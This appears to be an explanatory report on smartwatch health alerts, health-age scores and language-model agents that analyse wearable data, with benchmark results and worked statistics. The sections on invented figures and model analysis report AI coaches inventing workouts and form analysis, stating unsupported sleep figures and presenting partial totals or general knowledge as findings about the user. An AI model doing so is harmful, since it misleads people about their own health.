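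A person who receives an alert needs a different figure, the probability that they have hypertension. This probability, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common the condition is among people like them. Jordana Cohen and colleagues applied Apple's figures to the United States population in a JAMA research letter. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, an American Academy of Family Physicians article that covers the letter, gives the prevalence as 14% in adults under 30 and 45% in those aged 60 and over. Apple's figures give the following results for 1,000 wearers in each group.

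| | Under 30 (14% have hypertension) | 60 and over (45% have hypertension) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 58 | 185 |
| False alerts | 66 | 42 |
| Missed cases | 82 | 265 |
| Correctly no alert | 794 | 508 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 9% | 34% |

At either age, an alert is a good reason to check blood pressure with a cuff. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence, especially for an older wearer, whose chance of hypertension falls only from 45% to 34%. The University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen works, warns that not getting an alert could give people false confidence.

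These calculations assume the same accuracy at every age, but Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the younger group would probably have fewer true and false alerts and more missed cases. The feature detected 54% of cases of stage 2 hypertension, the more severe stage, which begins at 135/85 in home readings, and 30% of stage 1 cases. Of the 99 people in the study who got a false alert, 53 had blood pressure that was elevated but below the threshold for hypertension.

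All the figures come from Apple's own study, which Cohen's team acknowledged as a limitation, according to The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*. Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* asks whether participants took their blood pressure twice a day and whether they knew about the watch's notifications during the study. Apple also left 366 of the 2,229 participants out of the main analysis because they had too little data or had seriously departed from the protocol. People who wear a watch irregularly at home may resemble the excluded participants more than those in the main analysis.

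False alerts can also build up, because the software makes a new assessment every 30 days. Over a year, 62% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert if each assessment were independent (1 − 0.923¹²), but only 7.7% would if the same people triggered it every time. The true figure must be somewhere in between, since a person's blood vessels and watch change little from month to month. Repeated assessments also produce more true alerts, but Apple's published accuracy covers a single 30-day period, so the yearly rates of true and false alerts are unknown.

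Apple (2025) expected the feature to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in its first year. If it correctly alerted a million wearers at a sensitivity of 41%, it would miss about 1.4 million others with hypertension. It would also send between about 230,000 and 1.1 million false alerts if its positive predictive value were in the range in the table.

The reliability of heart-rhythm notifications depends even more on prevalence. The software checks the gaps between pulse beats for the irregular pattern of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke and is rare in young adults. A hypothetical notification with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, both far better than Apple's hypertension figures, would produce about one true alert and ten false ones in a group of 1,000 people of whom one has the disorder. If 50 of them had it, there would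 be about 48 true alerts and still about ten false ones.

### Google's hypertension study

Google announced its own system on 5 November 2026 in Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* and published the study in *Nature*. The system combines the optical pulse signal with data from the motion sensor, which can pick up the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat. According to IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, a neural network pretrained on more than 490,000 hours of unlabelled data converts 15-second stretches of these signals into sets of numbers, which the software averages over several days. The software then adds the person's height, as a stand-in for the length of the arteries, and calculates a probability of hypertension.

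The researchers tested the system on 196 people at five American clinical centres. None had a history of cardiovascular disease or took medicine for blood pressure. The reference was a cuff that takes readings automatically for 24 hours, the best available standard. The watch had a sensitivity of 65.8% and a clinic measurement had 55.3%, both with a specificity of 90%. 孙 (2026) notes in *智能手表能检测高血压 灵敏度与传统诊室测量相当* that the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 76 people with hypertension, of whom the watch identified 50 and the clinic 42. With so few people, the watch's true sensitivity could plausibly be between 55% and 76%.

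The reported positive predictive value was 80.6%, but 39% of the participants had hypertension. If 14% had it, as in the younger group in the table, the same accuracy would give a positive predictive value of about 52%.

Google also tested the watch as a second check on people whose first screening result was high. In this test, its positive predictive value was 96.7%, its sensitivity 78.4% and its specificity 90.9%. These figures could come from a group as small as 48 people, only 11 of them without hypertension, so the specificity may be based on very few people. Repeated home readings with a cuff found more cases than the watch but produced more false positives, according to 虎嗅网.

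*Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better* (DeGeurin, 2026) compares the result with the roughly 59% of cases that Apple's feature misses. Google's system may well be better, but the studies used different reference methods and participants, and nobody has compared the two watches on the same people. The study of Google's system also did not test whether wearers who got a warning checked it with a cuff, or whether anyone's blood pressure came down. The researchers caution that the system can't replace a cuff.

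### The dispute over Health Guardian

Google had already released a product of this kind, Health Guardian, which it began rolling out on 24 September. Its features include trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance (a weakened response to insulin that often precedes type 2 diabetes) and a measure of breathing during sleep. They are free on the Pixel Watch 3 and later models, but users of the Fitbit Air band will have to pay (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*).

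Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, objects that Google explains too little about how well the features work. Google describes its blood pressure feature, which can warn people about a serious condition, as backed by clinical research, but the small print limits it to "general wellness and informational purposes only". During a month of medical appointments, Boxall showed data from several wearables to doctors, nurses and paramedics, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. Boxall accepts that this is an anecdote, but it still points to a practical problem, since a warning to see a doctor is not much use if the doctor cannot judge how accurate it is.

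The *Nature* study is the closest thing to a reply from Google. Boxall last edited the article on 3 November, two days before Google announced the results, and it appeared on 7 November. IT之家 reports that the research provides the core technology for the blood pressure feature, so the complaint is now weaker for that feature. A doctor can look up the sensitivity and specificity in the study, although the released version might use a different alert threshold. The study does not cover the other two features, so a user warned about insulin resistance can't use it to work out how likely the warning is to be right.

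### Health age and projected trajectories

A health age combines several metrics into one number that is meant to be easier to understand. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, introduced "coachable health age", which uses four things a person can influence: resting heart rate, steps, sleep duration and minutes of activity at a raised heart rate. Earlier health ages often came from models trained to estimate a person's real age, and those models can rely on features nobody can change.

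The calculation starts from published hazard ratios, which give the risk of a disease at one level of a metric relative to a reference level:

health age = actual age + (1 ÷ 0.1) × sum of (weight × log of hazard ratio)

The 0.1 is used because the risk of death rises roughly 10% with each year of age, so a risk about 10% higher adds one year. The weights, between 0.48 and 0.88, reduce double counting, because people who walk a lot also tend to have more active minutes. Suppose Ruth averages 7,000 steps a day, seven hours of sleep and 245 active minutes a week. Her steps are below the reference of 8,000 and add 0.6 years, while her active minutes subtract 1.9. Her sleep and resting heart rate are within the reference ranges and add nothing. Her health age is therefore 46 + 0.6 − 1.9, or 44.7.

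The estimates in years need some caution because they combine research on different outcomes. The hazard ratio for steps comes from research on diabetes, the one for resting heart rate from research on heart failure, and the conversion to years from research on overall mortality. A year gained through walking may therefore not represent the same benefit as a year gained through a lower resting heart rate.

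Lee and colleagues tested whether health age predicts illness in 18,423 Americans who had no hypertension, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. After eight years, an estimated 79.3% of those with a health age above their actual age were still free of all three, compared with 82.4% of the rest, a real but small difference. Adding health age to a model that used age, sex and body mass index raised its C-index from 0.649 to 0.654. The C-index is the share of pairs of people that a model ranks correctly by risk, so the gain is about one more correctly ranked pair in 200.

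Health age also correlated moderately (0.51) with a modified version of an established heart-health score, more strongly than an age estimate from blood tests did (0.41). But two of the score's seven components, sleep and physical activity, came from the same wearable data as the health age, which would by itself raise the correlation.

The study's second part is a model that predicts how a person's resting heart rate and other metrics will change. It uses a few weeks of the person's metrics, plus their steps, sleep and exercise in each following week. The researchers pretrained it on 2.28 million person-weeks of data from about 97,000 people. Its forecasts accounted for 88% of the variation in resting heart rate, compared with 71% for assuming that the last value would not change.

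An advisor can use such a model to compare plans. The software projects 12 weeks under different combinations of steps, sleep and exercise, converts each result into a health age, and favours plans with a large projected reduction that don't depart too far from the person's habits. For one participant, the largest projected reduction was 6.7 years, but the software chose an easier plan with a projected reduction of 1.3 years. A language model then writes up the plan.

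Five lifestyle coaches compared these plans with plans from the same language model without the projections, and preferred the ones with projections in 71% of 245 comparisons. Five clinicians rated the exercise intensity as safe in almost all plans of both kinds, but found some projections too optimistic, especially reductions of four or five years within 12 weeks for people at high risk. Some plans for very active people who slept too little recommended even more steps.

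The coaches and clinicians judged the plans on paper, using old data, and no one followed the plans. The forecasting test only checked predictions of what happened when people acted as they chose, but an advisor also needs to predict what would happen if they acted differently.

### Why a correlation does not show what would help

The reasons for what people do can also affect their health. Someone coming down with a cold walks less, and the cold also raises their resting heart rate. In a year of records, days with more steps will then tend to have a lower resting heart rate, even if walking has no effect on it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their projections and list illness, stress and changes in diet or medication among the possible hidden causes. More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because it would contain the same pattern.

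The same difficulty arises with models built for a single person. In *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data*, Islam, Tadesse and colleagues collected stress ratings, heart rate, activity and blood pressure from 20 adults with hypertension in daily life. A model based on such observations might predict quite well when someone's blood pressure will rise, but it could not establish that a breathing exercise would prevent the rise. A work deadline might cause stress and also lead the person to drink coffee, miss lunch or sleep poorly, and these could be what raises the blood pressure.

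An app that searches for correlations will find some by chance. If it compares ten habits with five metrics, it makes 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about two or three will look meaningful even if none of the habits matters. Showing the user only the strongest correlation makes this worse, because chance is more likely to have inflated it.

### Testing a habit on randomised days

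Ruth can get better evidence by letting chance decide what she does. Suppose her records show that she sleeps less after drinking coffee in the afternoon. The coffee could be the cause, or she might drink it mainly on busy days that would have kept her awake anyway. To test this, her phone divides the next 28 days into pairs and randomly assigns coffee to one day of each pair and decaf to the other. Coffee days and decaf days are then equally likely to be busy, or to include a hot night, an argument or anything else that affects her sleep, even if she has never thought to record it.

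At the end, she compares her average sleep after the 14 coffee days with her average after the 14 decaf days. She should count each day as assigned, even if she drank coffee on a decaf day. If she moved those days to the coffee group, her reasons for drinking coffee would again affect the comparison.

One month may not be enough, however. With a night-to-night standard deviation of 50 minutes, the standard error of the difference is 50 × √(1/14 + 1/14), or 19 minutes, and the 95% confidence interval extends almost 40 minutes either way. If coffee shortens her sleep by 20 minutes, the experiment would probably miss it. Narrowing the interval to 20 minutes either way would take about 96 nights, more than most people would put up with to answer one question. A habit that shortens her sleep by an hour would be much easier to detect.

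The method also works only for some questions. The effect has to appear and fade quickly, or one day's coffee will influence the next day's result. If the effect lasts longer, Ruth can randomise whole weeks, but she then has far fewer units to compare. The method doesn't suit training for a higher VO2 max, which takes months and can't be switched off on alternate days. Her expectations can also affect the result, particularly if she rates her own sleep, so it would help if someone else made the coffee and didn't tell her which kind it was. Even a clear result applies only to Ruth and to the conditions of those weeks, which is enough if she only wants to know whether to stop drinking coffee after lunch.

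## How language models analyse device data

Comparing Ruth's sleep after 14 coffee days and 14 decaf days takes a few lines of code. A language model can write that code, but it can also read the 28 numbers and state an average without calculating one. Ruth might not notice which it had done. The accuracy of the figures depends a good deal on how the developer gives the model her data.

### Three ways to give a model the data

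The simplest way to give a language model device data is to paste it into the prompt as text, usually as a table with one row per day. The model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each one because it is likely to follow the text before it. To average 30 nights of sleep, it either writes out the calculation, and may make a mistake at any step, or gives a plausible number without doing so.

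The length of the data is also a problem. A watch that measures heart rate every five seconds produces 17,280 readings a day, so developers usually put daily summaries in the prompt instead, which lose detail such as whether the wearer ran intervals or jogged. In *BALMS* (2026), a set of tests on mental health and wearable data, agents gained far more from well-chosen past data and meaningful summaries than from raw sensor streams or room for more text in the prompt.

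A second way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024) introduced PH-LLM, an early Gemini model that Google researchers fine-tuned for sleep and fitness. Its training examples included case studies, each pairing one person's wearable data with experts' written observations and recommendations. The researchers tested whether PH-LLM could write such recommendations, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and predict from sensor data how people would rate their own sleep. The predictions were accurate only when the sensor values were fed directly into the network rather than as text.

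None of these tests shows whether PH-LLM can calculate a monthly average correctly, and Xu and Heydari criticise the work's limited focus on numerical reasoning. Expert case studies also take a lot of labour. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) describes later projects that used language models to generate the training examples, but these examples have to agree with the records they are supposed to describe.

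The third way is to build an agent that leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which repeats a cycle of planning, acting and reading the result. In one example, a user asks how to feel more awake during the day. PHIA searches the web and finds the usual advice to sleep seven to nine hours. It then writes Python code that calculates the user's average sleep, 7 hours 26 minutes, and the share of nights under seven hours, 30%. The average is within the recommended range, so the answer concentrates on the short nights.

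To test PHIA, the researchers generated 4,000 questions with a single correct answer, such as how many days in the last seven the user exceeded 5,000 steps. The data came from four synthetic users, created by a program trained on data from 30,000 real users. PHIA answered 84% correctly. Its underlying model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, scored 74% when it had to write its code in a single step and 22% when it received the data as text and ran no code. Most of the gain therefore came from running code, and a smaller part from checking the result and trying again.

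Another 172 questions had no single right answer. Twelve people who knew wearable data well rated 83% of PHIA's answers as acceptable or better, and seven data scientists checked the quality of the code. Together, the two groups spent about 650 hours. PHIA's code raised an error in 19% of the responses that used code, about half the rate of the single-step version. But no health experts judged the advice, and one rater set a low bar for personalisation, counting any answer that contained numbers from the user's data.

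The 84% is also less exact than it looks, because some of the reference answers are questionable. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) recalculated them from the published data and found that "the last seven days" covered eight days and that minutes of sleep meant time in bed. An agent that took the questions literally would lose marks for correct answers. Similarly, if Ruth asks how often she slept seven hours last week, the reply may count time in bed, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

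### From "Am I getting fitter?" to an answer

The data science agent in the Personal Health Agent, a later Google prototype, writes a plan in ordinary language before it writes code. Suppose Ruth asks on 1 December whether she is getting fitter.

The planning stage gets Ruth's question and a description of the available tables, with the name and meaning of each column and some summary statistics. One table has a row for each day, another a row for each workout, and a third gives typical values by age and sex. None has a column for fitness, so in Xu and Heydari's example the agent uses average daily steps and resting heart rate. But steps measure how much Ruth moves rather than how fit she is, and her resting heart rate could fall because of a new medicine. Her watch's VO2 max estimate is closer to what she means by fitness but, as described earlier, can be too noisy to show a few months'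 progress.

The agent then chooses which period to analyse. Ruth didn't give one, so it might take the last three months and compare September with November. This choice can determine the answer. If she had a cold in early September, her resting heart rate would have been high then and would seem to improve whether or not she trained.

Before calculating anything, the agent should check that there is enough data. Ruth wore her watch properly on 26 days in September and 24 in November, which is probably enough. If she had worn it properly on only six days in one of those months, the right answer might be that the data cannot show a change yet.

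Next comes a statistical test. Suppose Ruth's resting heart rate averaged 57.4 beats per minute in September and 55.6 in November, and varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference is

3 × √(1/26 + 1/24) = 0.85 beats per minute

The difference of 1.8 is therefore significant on a simple test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5. But the test assumes that each morning's reading is independent of the last, which is unlikely. If each reading has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, 50 mornings provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval then runs from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 4.2, so the improvement could be due to chance. An agent can do the first calculation correctly and still draw too strong a conclusion from it.

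In the second stage, the agent turns the plan into Python code and runs it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. If the code refers to a column called "resting_hr" but the table has "resting_heart_rate", Python stops with an error message. The agent receives this message along with the question and the plan, and corrects the code.

This works only for errors that stop the program. Suppose Ruth averaged 6,900 steps on the 26 days she wore the watch in September and 7,300 on the 24 days she wore it in November. If the code counts missing days as zero steps, the averages become 5,980 and 5,840. Her step count then appears to have fallen when it rose, and the program shows no error message.

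If the agent analyses the data correctly, Ruth reads that in November her resting heart rate was about two beats lower and she walked about 400 more steps a day. These changes fit with better fitness but are too small to be sure about. She can also ask the agent to compare her pace at the same heart rate on a familiar route, which would be closer to what a runner cares about.

Xu and Heydari tested the two stages separately, using models from the Gemini 2.0 family. In the planning test, the agent's plans scored 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash without the agent's structure. The largest difference was in checking whether there was enough data, where the agent scored 66.5% and the ordinary model 5.3%. The agent was not significantly better at choosing a statistical test, which the ordinary model already did well. Another copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the plans, and its scores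 agreed well with those of human data scientists in a separate check, which makes the circularity less of a concern.

For the coding test, seven data scientists turned 25 plans into precise programming tasks and wrote 173 checks for the results. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the checks on the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary model. Allowing up to five attempts raised the agent's pass rate to only 79.0%, probably because much of the faulty code ran without an error message. Neither test measures how often the whole process answers a question correctly. The process could fail in the plan, the code or the final explanation, and the coding test used only plans that experts had rated highly.

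### Results with newer models

Gemini Ultra 1.0 and Gemini 2.0 are now old, and later models make fewer mistakes with numbers in text. The improvement depends heavily on the questions asked.

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 ten-option multiple-choice questions built from the records of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of data per person. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 72.9%, and most models scored below 60%. GPT-5.4 scored 51.2% when given the data as a text table. Rearranging the table or adding summary statistics changed its score by less than two percentage points, and replacing the table with charts lowered it to 34–37%. Giving the model Python raised its score to 71.3%. Nearly all of the gain was on questions that required calculation, and scores on questions about what the data meant for health improved much less.

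One of their comparisons suggests that some models answer from general knowledge when they should use the person's data. The researchers asked models how closely two metrics moved together. GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time for pairs that are related by definition, such as steps and active calories, but only 15% of the time for pairs such as resting heart rate and stress, which were just as strongly related in these people's records. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 90% on both kinds of pair. If Ruth asks whether stress raises her resting heart rate, a weaker model may describe what is typical and present it as a finding about her.

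Code helps only if it fetches the right data. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22,573 questions about the diet, sleep, activity and mood of 100 people. The best score was 58.9%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the data in the prompt. Most models did worse when they had to write one database query and answer from what it returned. Only 36% of the GPT-4o queries that ran returned everything the question needed, but when they did, the final answer was right 96% of the time. With a small model, an agent that could split a question into parts, fetch data repeatedly and use tested tools for calculations did much better on the hardest questions, but still got most of them wrong.

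In AskWearables, a system built by Kodathala and colleagues, a language model translates the user's question into one of eight fixed operations, such as an average or a comparison of two periods, instead of writing code. Tested code does the calculation, and the user's chatbot gets the result with any warnings about the data. The researchers were testing their own employer's product, but they also report where it did badly.

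The study's 100 main questions were about ten synthetic people whose records had realistic faults. One person's phone and watch both counted the same steps, and a model given the records as text added the two counts and reported 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. The strongest current models rarely made this kind of mistake. Gemini 4 Neon scored only 82% from text, mainly because 18 of its answers hit the study's length limit.

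The table gives results for the same model with different access to the data. The rows use different questions, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Questions | Model | Data as text | One program or query | Agent or tested code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHIA, 4,000 questions | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 22% | 74% | 84% |
| WearableQA, 4,084 questions | GPT-5.4 | 51% | not tested | 71% |
| LifeAgentBench, hardest groups | Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 9% | 40% |
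| AskWearables, 100 questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | not tested | 98% |
| AskWearables, 100 questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | not tested | 100% |
| AskWearables, 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | not tested | 100% |
| Sample of 120 PHIA questions, marked as worded | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | not tested | 45% |
| Sample of 120 PHIA questions, marked as worded | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67% | not tested | 52% |

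In the last two rows, the fixed operations made good models worse. Many of the questions were about how many days something had happened on, but AskWearables returned only yes or no because its privacy rules require it to release as little as possible. The company has since changed this rule, and in a retest with six smaller models, AskWearables performed about as well as pasted text. It still has no operation for a median, so it should decline to give one, whereas an agent that writes its own code can give an answer but may get it wrong.

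These results don't fully show how well an advisor would answer Ruth. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined 53,587 tasks from eight sets of tests, including PHIA and LifeAgentBench. Data analysis dominated, and few tasks concerned earlier decisions, such as what to track. LifeAgentBench also uses questions built from templates and data in which missing and abnormal values had already been cleaned up. People ask vaguer questions about messier data, and they often don't know which follow-up question would expose a mistake.

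### The Washington Post's test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The tool was then open only to people from a waiting list. When the columnist asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave the columnist an F. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

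The reporter's doctor disagreed, saying the risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance would probably not pay for a further fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless". After the reporter connected medical records as well, the grade for cardiovascular health rose to a D. When the reporter repeated the question, the grade varied between an F and a B.

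ChatGPT based much of the poor grade on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, even though it also had the reporter's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. The column cites independent research in which Apple's estimates were 13% too low on average. ChatGPT also relied partly on heart rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main basis for the grade.

The reporter also asked for a chart of resting heart rate over the decade. The readings shifted noticeably whenever the reporter had bought a new watch, so at least part of the change probably came from the devices. ChatGPT treated the shifts as changes in health and had earlier advised talking to a doctor about a "notable increase". A data science agent could have caught the error by calculating a separate average for each watch. AskWearables does something similar, starting a new personal baseline whenever the device changes.

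OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before opening the service to more people. Changes in weighting could explain much of the variation. Suppose someone scores 40 out of 100 for VO2 max, 90 for blood pressure and 85 for cholesterol. If VO2 max counts for 80% of the grade and the other two for 10% each, the total is 49.5, an F on the usual American scale. If VO2 max counts for 10% and the others for 45% each, the total is about 83, a B. The measurements are the same in both cases, and neither grade is a miscalculation because there is no agreed formula for combining them.

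But weighting can't be the whole explanation, because in some conversations ChatGPT lost track of the reporter's age, gender and recent vital signs. It also sometimes left out blood tests it had access to.

Anthropic's Claude, which gained a similar feature a few days after ChatGPT, gave the reporter a C, with a D+ for VO2 max. When asked again, it gave grades between a C and a B−, and Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products were not meant for clinical assessments. The reporter objected that the chatbots could then have declined to give a grade, as both did when asked at what age the reporter might die. ChatGPT did better with narrower requests, such as plotting the data or showing how the reporter's activity had changed after having children.

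This is one person's experience with an early version, and OpenAI has changed the product since. Asking for a grade was also close to a worst case, because the model had to choose the metrics, period and weights itself. But it is an obvious request to make after uploading ten years of data.

Models can also give different answers when the same question is repeated, even if it has only one correct answer. Kodathala and colleagues asked six smaller models two sleep questions about each of their ten synthetic people, repeating each question five times. All five answers were identical in 49% of cases when the models read the data as text, and in 86% when they used AskWearables. Identical answers are not necessarily correct, however. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, was right all five times on 19 of the 20 questions when it read the data as text, but on only 14 when it used AskWearables.

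### Invented figures

The reporter's grades at least came from real measurements, whereas some users of Google's Health Coach have complained about workouts that never took place. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) covered an early report of one such workout in May. Gizmodo described the change from the Fitbit app to Google Health as "rocky", partly because of all the AI in the new app.

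TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collected more complaints in August. A user with a Fitbit Inspire got a workout summary that analysed exercise form, which the band cannot measure. Others said the AI mentioned 5am runs they had not done and a house move that had not happened, and repeatedly asked how a cruise was going before it had begun. Google had not replied to TechRadar's questions when the article was published. In September, TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’* reported that users were also complaining about food tracking.

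These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Google knows how many summaries the coach wrote in those months and people rarely post about a correct one. The language model may not have caused all the errors. One user's laundry folding appeared as a swim, which sounds like a mistake by the software that recognises activities from wrist movement. Another user took the band off for two hours and the app recorded sleep, perhaps because an algorithm took the lack of movement for rest. In both cases, the language model may have accurately summarised a false record.

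The analysis of exercise form is different because there was apparently no record to summarise. A model that has learned what workout summaries usually contain can fill in a missing part with something typical. Kodathala and colleagues saw this happen in a privacy test, where they had a chatbot write to the user's manager to move a meeting. They gave it only a rough comparison of the user's sleep with normal, without figures. In one draft, the chatbot wrote that the user had slept "about 5 hours".

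Developers can catch some invented figures by using ordinary software to check every number in a reply against the stored data before the user sees it. A form score with no matching measurement would fail this check. The check is less useful when a real number is described wrongly. In another of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B was asked for the week's total steps for someone with three days of missing data. AskWearables returned 29,680 steps for the other four days and warned that the true total was unknown, but the model reported 29,680 as the total for the week.

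## How advice is written and fitted to the person

Advice can be wrong for a person even if every number in it is right. An easy run may be sensible for most people after a short night's sleep, but not for someone who recently sprained an ankle. To fit advice to a person, a system needs health knowledge, as well as facts about them that a watch can't measure. It also has to find a change they are willing to make.

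### One question worked through

In Google's Personal Health Agent, a data science agent does the calculations, a domain expert agent interprets the figures using health knowledge and the person's records, and a coach agent talks with the user about what to change. An orchestrator decides which agents to use. Xu and Heydari give the example of a user who asks what their biggest sleep problem is and how they can improve.

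The orchestrator first works out what kind of help the user wants. The researchers had sorted 1,370 real health questions into four kinds: general knowledge, interpretation of personal data, wellness advice and symptoms. The sleep question asks for both interpretation and advice. The orchestrator puts one agent in charge of the reply, assigns others to support it, and gives each a narrower question. For a request like this, the coach would normally lead and the data science agent would supply the figures. The figures here show that the user sleeps long enough, but deep sleep makes up only about 12.7% of the night and the readiness score averages 48.9.

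The domain expert checks whether such figures matter. It breaks the question into points it can verify, chooses a tool, reads the result and looks further if needed. Its tools include web search, the research databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, and Data Commons, a collection of public statistics. The reply in the example compares the user's deep sleep with a recommended 20–25% and their readiness with an ideal of 70–100. It cites the National Sleep Foundation for a link between deep sleep and readiness.

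The diagnosis is weaker than it sounds. In a seven-hour night, 12.7% deep sleep is 53 minutes and 20% is 84 minutes. That 31-minute difference is about as large as the average error Schyvens and colleagues found for some devices, although the errors were much smaller for the two Fitbits they tested. Readiness scores are also calculated partly from sleep, so a low score adds little independent evidence. Looking up more facts about deep sleep would not solve either problem.

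Before the user sees the reply, the leading agent checks whether the draft is accurate and complete and uses the available data, partly to stop the system asking for information it already has. In the example, the coach holds back its recommendations and asks whether the user has a bedtime routine and feels rested in the morning, which are good questions because a watch can't answer them. But it also asks what time the user goes to bed and gets up, which should already be in the wearable data. The same agent leads the reply and checks it, so it may overlook the same thing twice.

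### Illness, injury, medicines and pregnancy

Most health knowledge is about people in general, and some people are exceptions. Xu and Heydari give the example of vigorous exercise, which is good for most people but could be dangerous for someone with certain heart conditions.

A medicine or a pregnancy can change both the meaning of the data and the right advice. Beta-blockers limit how far the heart rate rises during exercise, so if Ruth took them, a plan to run at 150 beats per minute could push her much too hard. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate for months, and an advisor with no record of it might keep recommending rest. A long run can lower glucose dangerously in someone who takes insulin, so a plan that suits Ruth could be unsafe for that person without a clinician's advice.

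The system can get these facts from medical records or from the user. In Xu and Heydari's study, the records contained only blood tests, so the agent depended on questionnaires and conversation for everything else. A user who doesn't realise that a medicine affects heart rate may never mention it.

A model that has been told about a limitation may not apply it to every part of a plan, so developers can write some limits as fixed rules. *Keepace.ai* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese fitness platform Keep, describes such rules for a language model that writes workout plans. The rules reduce jumping exercises for beginners, require rest between exercises that use the same movement, and exclude high-impact movements late in a session, when people are tired and have less control. The company used the rules to prepare the model's training examples. Training on these examples makes unsafe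 plans less likely but can't prevent them entirely, so a developer would also want to check each finished plan.

In Keep's own tests, the model scored 92.88, compared with 87.04 for the general model it was built from. The total is a weak measure of safety, because only two of the 35 criteria Keep uses to judge workout plans fall under exercise safety. If all 35 counted equally, a plan could fail both and still score 94%. A language model did the scoring, using the same criteria Keep had used to select the training examples.

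### Questions, goals and motivational interviewing

To design the coach, Google's researchers interviewed 11 experts in fields such as sleep, fitness and life coaching. The experts wanted the coach to find out each person's goal, why it mattered to them and what they had already tried, and to revise its suggestions when the person objected.

The coach's method draws on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about making a change. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what they have understood, and helps people put their own reasons for changing into words. Suppose Ruth would like more sleep, but the hour after 10 pm is the only time she has to herself. If the coach tells her to go to bed earlier, she will probably argue for keeping that hour. If it asks which part of the evening she would miss least, she might answer that she enjoys her book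 but not the half hour on her phone before it, and so suggest the change herself.

The coach also helps turn a vague wish into a goal that is specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. "Sleep better" might become "put the phone away at 10.15 on work nights for the next two weeks". Ruth can tell each evening whether she has done this. Thirty more minutes of deep sleep would be a worse goal, because she can't control it directly.

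Advice is hard to time well. In pilot tests, the researchers put all the coaching instructions into one prompt, and the model either gave advice before it had enough information or kept asking questions without ever giving advice. They therefore added a module that confirms with the user that it has enough information, then determines when to make a recommendation. Another module detects when the conversation is over and ends it with a summary.

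In a test with 31 people, 26 conversations with the coach came to a natural end, compared with 23 for an ordinary Gemini model told to act as a helpful coach. But the ordinary model did better at helping users measure their progress, scoring 61.3% against 48.7%. Xu and Heydari suggest that their coach spent more of the conversation on questions and goals, and they gave progress more weight in the complete system.

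### Testing the whole system

The test data came from a study in which 1,165 people shared Fitbit records, blood tests and health questionnaires. With help from clinicians, the researchers identified the ten most common health profiles in this group and picked five people at random for each. The 50 people ranged from healthy people in training to people with diabetes or high blood pressure. Doctors helped add a background story and a health need for each person.

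Forty-five users each took on the profile closest to their own health and talked to three systems without knowing which was which. One was the complete Personal Health Agent, and another was a version of PHIA, Google's earlier single-agent system. In the third, all three specialist agents answered every question separately and an orchestrator merged their answers. Three professional health coaches then rated the conversations.

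| What was tested | Judges | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, 2,145 exam questions | Answer key | Same Gemini model without the agent's tools | 83.6% correct against 81.8% |
| Domain expert, 50 personal questions | 17 users | Same | 96.9% of answers trustworthy against 38.7% |
| Domain expert, 30 health summaries | 5 doctors | Same | 65% useful or very useful against 30% |
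| Coach, conversations | 31 users | Gemini told to act as a coach | Preferred on five of six coaching themes, by 61–71% |
| Coach, same conversations | 3 coaching experts | Same | Preferred on all six themes, by 65–72% |
| Whole system, live conversations | 45 users | Separate agents; PHIA | Ranked first by 47%, against 29% and 24% |
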